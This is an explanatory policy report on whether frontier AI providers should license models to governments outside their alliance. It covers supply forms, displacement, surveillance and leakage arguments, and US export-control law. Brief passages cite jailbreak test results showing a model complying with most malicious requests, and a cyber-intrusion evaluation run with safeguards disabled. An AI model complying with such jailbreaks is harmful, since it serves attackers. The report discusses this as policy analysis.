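# Licensing frontier AI models to governments outside the provider's alliance

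## What a government borrows when it licenses a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The few companies that make these models are nearly all in the United States and China, so governments elsewhere usually have to get them from a foreign supplier. The provider is the company that makes the model and licenses it. The home government has legal authority over the provider and can allow, set conditions on or forbid the license. The borrower government is the foreign government that uses the model, under terms that the provider or the home government can end. Whether this arrangement can work for a borrower outside the home government's alliances depends on law and contracts, and to a large extent on where the model physically runs.

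A government that licenses a frontier model is in effect borrowing it, because the government gets to use the model while somebody else keeps the power to end that use. Companies sell this access through subscriptions and partnerships, often under the label "sovereign AI", which loosely means AI under a country's own control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reviews what five large US technology companies offer to governments. It finds that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells access rather than ownership, so a partner country can adapt the product to its language and priorities but cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe access as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, even from allies. Their main evidence is from June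 2026, when a US order led the company Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer.

A government can also run into problems with a licensed model while the license is still in force. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, cites a warning from Australia's national science agency that foreign models might become too costly, inaccessible or "abruptly changed in some way". Some governments therefore seek legal assurances of access to foreign models, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*.

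### Weights and inference

A trained model is a set of computer files. The largest files hold the weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights determine how the model prioritises different parts of a user's input. Running the trained model to get answers or actions is called inference. Training a frontier model takes a huge one-off effort, while inference happens every time someone sends a prompt. Inference needs chips and electricity but no contact with the model's maker.

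*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) says that an outsider who wants to run a model independently needs its complete weights, its tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), a description of its architecture and enough code to run it. Anyone with all of these and enough chips can run the model without the provider. The hardware required can be substantial. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a domestic facility for sensitive government work at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is still far below the cost of training a frontier model, so having the weights is worth a great deal to a borrower.

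### Three forms of supply

A provider can keep the model on its own servers and let the borrower use it over a network (remote access). It can run the model in a data centre on the borrower's territory (in-country hosting). Or it can hand over the weights.

| | Remote access | In-country hosting run by the provider | Transfer of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompts? | The borrower and, unless the terms or the technology prevent it, the provider | The borrower, and any provider staff with administrative access | The borrower alone |
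| Who can change the model? | The provider | The provider; the borrower can adjust only what the provider's tools allow | The borrower |
| Who can switch it off? | The provider, on its own decision or on the home government's order | The provider, likewise; the borrower can also shut the site | The borrower alone |
| What remains after a break? | The borrower's own records and saved outputs | The same, plus the building and perhaps the chips | A working model, without updates or support |

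An invented case illustrates these differences. The health ministry of a country with no defence treaty with the United States licenses an American model to summarise patient records and draft letters to clinics. A year later, the interior ministry, which runs the police, wants to use the same model.

Under remote access, patient records leave the country each time a doctor asks for a summary. The provider can update the model or tighten its filters overnight, and the health ministry will find out from the results. If the provider closes the account, the ministry keeps the summaries it has saved but can't produce new ones. The interior ministry needs its own account, so the provider can refuse the police and continue serving the hospitals. But if the health ministry shares its login with the police, the provider can detect this only from the pattern of use.

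A model's provider often relies on other companies for computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. These suppliers are American too, so the home government can send an order to them as well as to the provider.

Hosting a model in the borrowing country keeps patient records there, as the law requires for many health ministries, but the provider still administers the model and remains under its home government's authority. OpenAI's Stargate projects abroad allow this kind of hosting, in data centres that governments and local companies help finance. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and Meinhardt and colleagues take that promise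 as an admission that the exposure to American law remains. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues similarly that partner countries decide how to configure the systems and what rules govern their use, while the underlying chips, models and cloud stay American in origin or control.

How much the provider keeps depends on who operates the site. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the cloud offerings into three types:

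- **Run by the US company.** It owns and operates the cloud and adds software controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, which makes stored data unreadable to Microsoft. A model still has to read a prompt in order to answer it, so such keys do not settle who can see the data during use.
- **Run by a local partner.** A domestic company operates the cloud and manages administrative access, using American technology. France has two such ventures: S3NS, which builds on Google Cloud, and Bleu, which builds on Microsoft Azure.
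- **Disconnected.** The system stands alone, in some cases without any internet connection, and local staff with security clearance manage it. Governments choose this mostly for defence and critical infrastructure. Some analysts doubt how complete the disconnection is, and suspect that European defence agencies remain open to a remote shutdown.

These arrangements are for clouds, and a provider must still agree to put its best model in one. In the invented case, an American operator would receive the interior ministry's request and could refuse it, but the ministry's police can enter the building. If a local partner is in charge, the partner opens the accounts, and the provider knows only what the partner reports. A disconnected site might keep answering police queries long after relations break down, unless the provider has encrypted the weights and can withhold the key.

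A government that receives the model's weights is hardly borrowing the model any more. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, show what it could then do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the benefits for users: they can inspect and adapt the model, keep sensitive data on their own premises and work without a reliable internet connection. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that a security agency can train the model further on classified data without involving the vendor. A private transfer to a single government would give it the same abilities. Its health ministry could also copy the files to the interior ministry in an afternoon. The contract might forbid this, but the provider would probably never know. If relations with the provider later broke down, both ministries would still have a working model, which would become outdated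 only as newer ones appeared.

Remote access is therefore fully a loan, and in-country hosting is a loan only while the provider keeps practical control of the machines. Transferring the weights is closer to a sale in which the buyer promises to follow certain terms.

### Who counts as outside the alliance

A non-allied government has no defence alliance with the home government. For US providers, this group ranges from partners without a treaty, such as the Gulf states and India, to the countries restricted under US chip rules. Countries that deal with both Washington and Beijing fall in between. The restricted countries are Macau and the arms-embargoed states in Country Group D:5, which include China, Russia and Iran. China has hardly any defence treaties, so almost every foreign government that uses a Chinese model is non-allied in this sense.

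A treaty is a rough guide to shared interests. The United Arab Emirates has no NATO-style treaty with the United States, yet Woodward and Rogoyski report that it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. It was also the first major foreign partner in Stargate, although the advocacy group Freedom House rates the country "not free". The UAE therefore shares an interest with the United States in AI, but not its alliances or political system.

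Allies can also face limits on access. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI technology. It gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment, imposed near-total restrictions on arms-embargoed countries, and capped the computing power that everyone else could import. Some allies were in the capped group and objected. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Allies can distrust the United States too. After decades of alliance with Washington, European states paid for their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny them GPS in a crisis.

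Besides checking whether a government is a treaty ally, a provider has to ask how that government would use the model and whom it might share the model with.

### What governments want the models for

Most of the deals governments announce concern ordinary administration. By June 2026 Meinhardt and colleagues had found 18 initiatives under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for foreign governments. Six deal only with education, and several others customise ChatGPT for public services. Abu Dhabi aims to have a fully "AI-native" government by 2027. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects, lists a $3.54 billion cloud there with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, which its operator, Oracle, links to that goal.

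Having the newest model matters most in cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test, published by a British and an American government agency in July 2026, in which models tried to break into a simulated corporate network. A human expert would need about twenty hours to do this. The strongest closed models, whose weights the provider keeps, succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The testers had turned off the models' system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get that performance, but the result explains why governments want comparable tools for their own use. In July 2025, a Google AI agent had already found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in time for it to be fixed before attackers could exploit it. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, ranking software patches by urgency and reviewing code, does not require a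 frontier model, as Woodward and Rogoyski concede.

There is little public information about the use of these models for intelligence and military planning. CNAS names access to advanced capabilities for defence and intelligence as one motive behind national AI projects. Chavez observed in 2024 that very few governments mention such aims in public, though he thought they were probably there in the background. Many of the disconnected clouds are also classified. A count of announced deals will therefore understate these uses. A system that condenses patient files can also condense informants' reports, so the interior ministry in the invented case does not need a different product.

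### How few states host a developer

Few governments could meet these needs at home. CNAS says that 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, and that companies in those two countries developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. The computing figure is based on data from May 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. In a newer estimate based on customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

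The distribution is even more uneven when counted by owner. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies held just over 5 percent. The Chinese figures are uncertain. Economists at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the cluster data for China as a lower bound, and the 5 percent excludes smuggled chips, which on Epoch AI's median estimate would make up roughly a third of China's total. Even a generous correction would leave the United States far ahead, and it would not raise the other countries' totals.

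Wealthy allies are in much the same position as everyone else. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than Amazon and Anthropic's single cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana. Catching up is expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at three to five billion dollars, and frontier training costs keep rising. But they grant that a determined state can always build last year's model, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months.

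Governments are still trying to build their own AI. CNAS (2026) counts 11 state-backed AI projects in India, more than in any other country, and the UAE and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment worldwide. But more than three-fifths of the 185 projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. CNAS also notes that national data centres built to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually run on American chips.

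## The case for and against licensing to a non-allied government

The few companies that make frontier models, and their home governments, have to decide which other governments to serve. Limiting the models to treaty allies would leave out most of the world's states, including large customers such as India. Serving everyone would give hostile armies and secret police the same tools as hospitals. Much of the dispute is about what a government would do if the provider refused it.

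### What a refused government does next

The Trump administration has built its export policy partly on the idea that China will supply whatever the United States does not. Its 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, created the American AI Exports Program, which supports foreign sales of packages that combine chips, cloud services, models and applications. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

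The argument for licensing is that a government that wants AI will get it from somebody, and if an American company refuses, the government will probably turn to a Chinese supplier or download an open-weight model. If so, refusal only moves the activity to a place where the American side can neither see nor limit it. Vinicius Santana Gomes (2026) makes this argument in full for open-weight models in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He expects restrictions to push demand towards informal channels and providers outside Western regulation. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips within eight months, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people get around restrictions, but not that a government would change suppliers. Pablo Chavez comes closer to showing that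 in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, observing that Chinese companies increasingly offer poorer countries affordable, ready-made systems in markets that American firms neglect because the returns are low.

A government that switched would also get a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a US government test of jailbreaking, or tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse. DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model from 2025, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8 percent. Anthropic reports the same pattern in more recent Chinese models.

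The figures in Anthropic's paper, which the company uses to argue for keeping China behind, also weaken the displacement argument. Anthropic estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead and says that businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. China is also short of chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output in 2026 will be 4 percent of Nvidia's in total processing performance. A refused government would therefore get a weaker model, and perhaps only limited use of it. That matters a great deal for finding software flaws but very little for drafting letters to clinics, so the displacement argument is strongest for ordinary administration.

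Sudden withdrawal may drive customers away faster than a steady refusal. Cameron Kerry argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the June 2026 order damaged the administration's own export strategy, because governments will not build on technology they distrust. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance of internet traffic. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, but people elsewhere concluded that it applied to them and began looking for alternatives to American technology. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the thinking behind the export programme no longer matters to decision makers in Washington. The White House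 answered that it was balancing innovation against national security, and a consultant in the same article thought the order could be a one-off.

Both critics mainly worry about whether the United States is a reliable supplier, and Kerry focuses mostly on allies. Other governments had started to hedge well before June. Chavez counted roughly 40 government-backed AI projects in 2024 and nearly 130 by January 2026, so the order may have sped up the trend but did not start it.

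### Revenue and standards

Frontier models are expensive to develop, and foreign customers help pay for them. Customers also tend to adopt the technical and security practices that come with a product. People who want American companies to stay ahead and American practices to spread therefore have a reason to favour selling widely. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) describes global expansion as one key to making OpenAI's huge investments pay off. When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, it also asked partner governments to invest in its Stargate data-centre project. It presented the programme as "democratic AI" and an alternative to authoritarian versions, and one of its stated principles was that governments should not use AI to amass control.

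The White House wants its export programme to spread American standards and governance models to other countries. It offers loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance for the export packages it selects. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* explains that the administration plans to support deals that meet US-approved security requirements.

Revenue is a stronger reason to build a large export business than to accept any one customer. A single ministry's subscriptions are probably small next to what a frontier developer raises from investors, so a provider can usually afford to turn one down. The argument about standards is also limited, because a government that buys an American system adopts its security rules and file formats, but the purchase does not commit its police to American ideas about civil liberties.

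### Shared defence and fair access

Countries run much of the same software, so a flaw in a web browser is as dangerous in Jakarta as in Chicago. Attackers can also use a badly defended network in one country as a base for attacks on another. If a frontier model helps foreign defenders fix these weaknesses, it also makes the provider's own country safer, which gives that country a selfish reason to share it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them into an attack. Anthropic cites Firefox as an example of what defenders could gain. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that Anthropic had at first restricted this programme to American participants.

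But finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and a licensed government could use the same model to look for weaknesses in American ones. The Firefox example also suggests a safer way to share the benefit. The browser's developers had the model, and everyone who installs the update is safer, whether or not their government has a license. Shared defence is therefore mostly a reason to give the model to the people who maintain widely used software. It supports licensing the government itself when the software is specific to one country, such as a national tax system or the controls of a power grid, because nobody abroad is likely to check that code.

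The fairness argument is that those who control frontier AI should let others use it. AI could bring large benefits to health, education and public services, and most states can't build a frontier model, however well they govern themselves. George Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, warns that a few countries could pull so far ahead that the rest would struggle to catch up. Osborne has a commercial interest, since he runs OpenAI for Countries, but the disparity is real. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs.

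A sceptic could reply that these states only have to wait for prices to fall. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in two years. He answers that a country with cheap access to a foreign company's servers still depends on that company and doesn't gain the means to train its own model. Another objection is that the people with the strongest claim to these benefits are patients, pupils and farmers, and a provider can serve them through a health or agriculture ministry without taking on any obligation to the army.

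### Military and intelligence uses

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a stark case against such licensing in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects that AI will soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A state with 100 million of these geniuses could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If AI becomes the main source of military power, a provider that licenses it to a possible opponent is arming that opponent.

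According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support offensive cyber operations. Anthropic expects that a regime could deploy a new model's abilities within weeks.

In Amodei's picture, the state has the whole data centre. Under remote access, a borrower gets only as many copies of the model as the provider chooses to run for it, so a capped account for one ministry would provide far less capability than a "country of geniuses". A cap offers less protection against cyber operations, because a single good exploit can open many networks. The Chinese example also shows that an army can get AI without an American license. The harm a license adds is the difference between what the army can do with the licensed model and what it could do with its best alternative. Anthropic estimates that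 for China this difference is at least several months of progress. A license might help a state without its own developer more, because that state would otherwise have to rely on whatever open-weight model it could run.

The Cairo Review objects that if American companies treat AI as an asset to keep from China, Beijing will see them as part of a national security project and their safety standards as a tool of exclusion. It instead supports a suggestion by OpenAI's Chris Lehane for a global governance body, possibly including China, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* is harsher and accuses Anthropic of refusing to consider contrary evidence. These are serious objections to a policy of staying ahead regardless of the consequences, but they aren't arguments for giving the Chinese military access to the models. The two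 governments can talk about safety without one licensing models to the other, and Anthropic says it supports such talks.

### Surveillance and repression at home

A repressive ruler needs police, censors and informers, some of whom will refuse orders or do the job badly. AI could take over much of their work, so a license might remove one of the few practical limits on a repressive government. Amodei made this argument in a January 2026 essay, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. The Decoder lists the four tools that worry Amodei most: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the top threat, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, and only then other autocracies, which include many non-allied licensees.

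Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combined facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications. They largely used specialised tools, so withholding a frontier language model would not have prevented this. But such a model could read millions of private messages and estimate what each writer thinks of the government, which would otherwise take a great many officers.

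The displacement argument also applies to police surveillance, because a police force could try to do the same work with an open-weight model. But the argument is weaker here than for hospital administration, where switching to a worse model leaves patients worse off. A worse surveillance tool may benefit the people under surveillance. By refusing a license, the provider also avoids taking part, which matters morally even if the police find another supplier.

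### Leakage and freed experts

A license to one government can end up serving another, even if the provider trusts the licensee. A state friendly with the licensee may want the model, and the licensee's staff and accounts may be easier to reach than the provider's own systems. An official might share a login or sell access. A rival developer could also use the licensee's account for distillation, which means training its own model on the licensed model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale.

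The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) mentions reports that China had gained access to Mythos. The Cairo Review treats some Chinese access as possible, though it doubts that this was the main reason for the June order. Even if the reports are accurate, they don't show that China got access through a government licensed to use the model. Licensing to a non-allied state would give a rival another possible route to access. The added risk depends on the licensed government's motives as well as its computer security, since a government that relies on the rival for trade or weapons might hand over access deliberately.

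The last argument against licensing applies even if the licensed government follows every rule. Suppose a government employs 200 security engineers, 150 of whom review code and install patches. It licenses a model for defensive work only, and the model does half the work of those 150 people. The government can then reassign the equivalent of 75 engineers to breaking into foreign networks without using the model. Economists know the same problem from foreign aid, where a grant for schools can free a government's own money for arms. Amodei's description of advanced AI as a "country of geniuses" raises the same issue, because a state that gets more skilled labour for one task can move its people to another.

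A model licensed for legitimate work could still aid hostile work by freeing skilled staff to do it. The provider's records would not reveal this, because every prompt would be legitimate. However, the same reasoning would rule out selling almost anything useful, including spreadsheets and tractors, which also free up workers. The concern is strong only when a shortage of skilled people limits the hostile work, the same people can do both jobs, and the government wants the hostile work done. Cyber operations can meet all three conditions. A model that marks school essays is unlikely to meet them, because the teachers it frees are unlikely to become hackers.

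### Amodei's position and Gulf money

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the benefits of AI among its members and deny adversaries access to the supply chain. Membership would not be limited to existing allies, and "less naturally aligned" countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. The US government has moved towards something similar but looser. CEPA reports that at the G7 summit in France, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models.

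Amodei allows no such flexibility on China. In the January essay, as quoted by thezvi, he opposes selling chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He likens the argument for spreading American technology to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison fits hardware and model weights, which the seller cannot take back, better than it fits an account, which the provider can close.

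The prospect of Gulf investment has tested Amodei's views. On 20 July 2025 he sent Anthropic's staff a message about seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Abdul-Rahman Oladimeji's *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (2025) reports that he put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his admission that the investment would "enrich dictators". The American Bazaar reports that he wanted to limit the investors to a purely financial stake, and that the company had earlier declined Saudi money.

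Anthropic then accepted investment from the Gulf. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (September 2025) reported that the Qatar Investment Authority was a significant investor in a $13 billion funding round. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $30 billion round that included the Qatari fund and was co-led by MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Both also joined the following $65 billion round, which, according to Zawya, valued Anthropic at $965 billion. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, and MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

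An investor gets a share in the company's value, while a licensee gets to use the model, so Anthropic can consistently accept investment and refuse to license. Still, the episode shows how strong the revenue argument is. Amodei took the money even though he thought it would strengthen rulers he disapproves of, because he believed the alternative was falling behind.

### Can a license cover civil use only?

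A provider that accepts some arguments from each side will want to serve a government's hospitals but not its army. This is difficult because the same model can serve both, and many of their tasks look alike. A model that plans food deliveries after an earthquake can also plan ammunition deliveries. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* lists education, health, cybersecurity and disaster relief among the areas that OpenAI for Countries now covers. Education and health are clearly civil, but armed forces take part in cybersecurity and disaster relief almost everywhere.

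One ministry can also give another the model's output without sharing the model. In the hypothetical health ministry case, the model turns a million patient files into short, searchable summaries. The interior ministry can then order the health ministry to hand over the summaries and use an ordinary database to search them for people with gunshot wounds from a protest. No police officer has used the model, and the health ministry has used it only for the licensed purpose.

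It is also unclear who decides what counts as civil. Police work, border control and tax investigations are civil functions in most legal systems, so a licensee could in good faith classify much of its surveillance as civil. Anthropic has had this kind of dispute with its own government. According to The Cairo Review, the company supported lawful national security work but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly pushed back. A military customer can argue that a vendor should have no veto over lawful uses, and a foreign government could make the same argument, citing its own laws.

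Anthropic's two limits are defined by acts, which makes them more stable than a division between civil and military use. A provider can usually tell whether a named hospital group is using its account to summarise records, and it can ban every customer, civil or military, from tracking individuals. "Civil use only" can therefore work as a rule about which bodies get accounts and what they may ask the model to do. It can't guarantee that the effects stay civil, because outputs can be passed to the military and experts whose time the model frees can move to military work. A provider should offer such a license only to a government whose likely misuse of those side effects it could tolerate.

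### Three borrowers compared

The table below applies these arguments to an American provider and three possible licensees. Scores run from 1 to 5, and 5 is always the strongest reason to refuse. They are judgements meant to illustrate the reasoning, and another analyst could defend different numbers.

| Borrower | Conflict of interest | Harm from the worst likely use | Ability to guard the model | What the scores suggest |
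|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | **2.** Owns stakes in three American developers and has accepted US export conditions | **4.** Surveillance and repression at home | **3.** Well funded, but has ties to China as well as to the United States | Remote access for named civil bodies; none for police or intelligence |
| India | **2.** Relies on American chips while building its own models to reduce dependence | **3.** Cyber or military operations against a neighbour | **3.** Many public and private operators would handle the access | Broad civil access; case-by-case decisions on cyber defence |
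| China | **5.** Both governments see themselves as strategic competitors | **5.** Military use and automated repression on a very large scale | **5.** Could keep other states out, but its own developers are the likeliest to copy the model | No state access; shared software patches and safety talks instead |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a low score in one column doesn't cancel a high one in another. The UAE has little reason to use an American model against the United States, but its security services could still use one against dissidents in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's score for harm would fall if the provider could be confident that those services had no access to the model or its outputs.

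India's scores depend more on the kind of model. Chavez describes a national programme that distributes subsidised computing power across several providers and funds Indian language models. With those alternatives, India would lose little if an American company refused to license it an ordinary assistant, and the refusal would mostly confirm its reasons for depending less on such companies. The stakes are higher for a model that can break into networks, because India borders a nuclear-armed rival.

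For China, the first two scores would justify refusal even if the third were much lower. The displacement argument is weak here because China already has capable developers, and its government will use their models whatever American companies decide. A Chinese provider filling in the same table would probably give India a higher score for conflict of interest, since the two countries have a border dispute.

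## The home government's legal power over foreign access

An American provider may need its own government's permission to serve a foreign government ministry, even one it considers a suitable customer. Most of the government's power to restrict such access comes from export-control law, which officials developed for machines, chemicals and blueprints. That law fits AI chips well but model weights less well. Before June 2026, companies generally assumed that it did not cover a foreign official's use of a model hosted on a server in the United States.

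### How an export license works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a company needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use.

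BIS gives each kind of product it controls a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Products without a specific number are still subject to the regulations, but companies can send them to most countries freely. License requirements also depend on the destination, so BIS may require a license to send a chip to Vietnam but not to Germany. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporting advanced chips to about 40 countries required a license before November 2026.

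The end user can matter more than the destination. A company headquartered in China needs a license to receive these chips anywhere in the world, and BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance that this requirement still applied. The end use can also trigger a license requirement, even for a product with no specific export control classification number, such as when the buyer intends to use it for weapons of mass destruction. A supplier cannot avoid the rules by not asking questions, because they define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that a fact is true.

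A license permits particular transactions, and BIS can attach conditions to it. BIS also announces in advance how it will treat applications. It applies a presumption of denial to direct sales of advanced chips to the restricted countries, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes a limited case-by-case route for weaker chips going to China or Macau. The rules still apply after the first shipment, when someone sends the chips on to another country or transfers them within the same one.

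An export can also happen without anything leaving the United States. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is a foreign citizen, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States.

BIS can also require a single company to get a license for named exports by sending it an "is-informed" letter. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first, so it can act within hours. A foreign government therefore can't tell from published rules alone what an American provider may supply.

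### The rise and fall of the weights control

The Biden administration was the first to try to control model weights themselves, through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The rule created classification 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models and excluded open-weight models. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, explains that the count included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing data. A developer therefore couldn't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

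The rule required a license to send such weights to any country and combined this requirement with the three tiers of countries described earlier. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the allies in the top tier, and India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states are not among them.

BIS also used the weights control to restrict the rental of computing power, which it had previously treated as outside its reach. A Chinese company could rent chips in a foreign data centre, train a model there and take the finished weights home. As National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains, BIS created a presumption that some rentals of this kind would end in an unlicensed export of 4E091 weights.

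In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would burden companies and damage relations with second-tier countries, according to Mondaq's *Reversal Of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules* (2025). But BIS made the announcement in a press release, and the rule remained in the regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the GAO considered the non-enforcement order a rule itself, subject to the law requiring agencies to submit their rules to Congress.

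BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the removed provisions, which were the tiers, classification 4E091, and a related rule that had extended the control to some model weights produced abroad. The main provisions BIS kept concern chips. One is a worldwide rule that keeps certain foreign-made chips under American control even after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign server.

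### What still reaches weights

No U.S. export classification now lists AI model weights, so an American company can send closed weights to most countries without a license specific to weights. The Indonesian government, for example, would need a license to import a server, but ordinarily would not need one for the model installed on it. This is odd because weights are far easier to copy than chips.

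The US government still has several broader powers. Embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea cover nearly everything an American company might supply. The rules on dangerous end uses apply to any item subject to the export regulations, so they would cover weights sent to a military intelligence service in China if weights count as software or technology. BIS can also send the provider an is-informed letter, which notifies it that a specific export requires a license. A provider that plans to install weights abroad would be wise to ask BIS first, since the files can't be recovered if a letter arrives after the transfer.

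The regulations exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, so they largely do not cover open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work only "at the right chokepoints". Chips are the most obvious chokepoint.

Congress or BIS could bring back controls on model weights, but they might face a constitutional challenge. American courts treat some computer code as speech, and the government can rarely require a license to speak. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech. A developer who wants to publish weights could make this challenge more easily than a company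 that wants to deliver them privately to one government.

### Is remote access an export?

Under remote access, only text crosses the border, and for years BIS held that such a service was not an export. It published advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies widely relied on. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

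The Commerce Department departed from this view on 12 June 2026. In an is-informed letter, Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, much as the deemed export rule would.

The department claimed two legal grounds, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published by Mondaq (2026). The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China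 and Russia.

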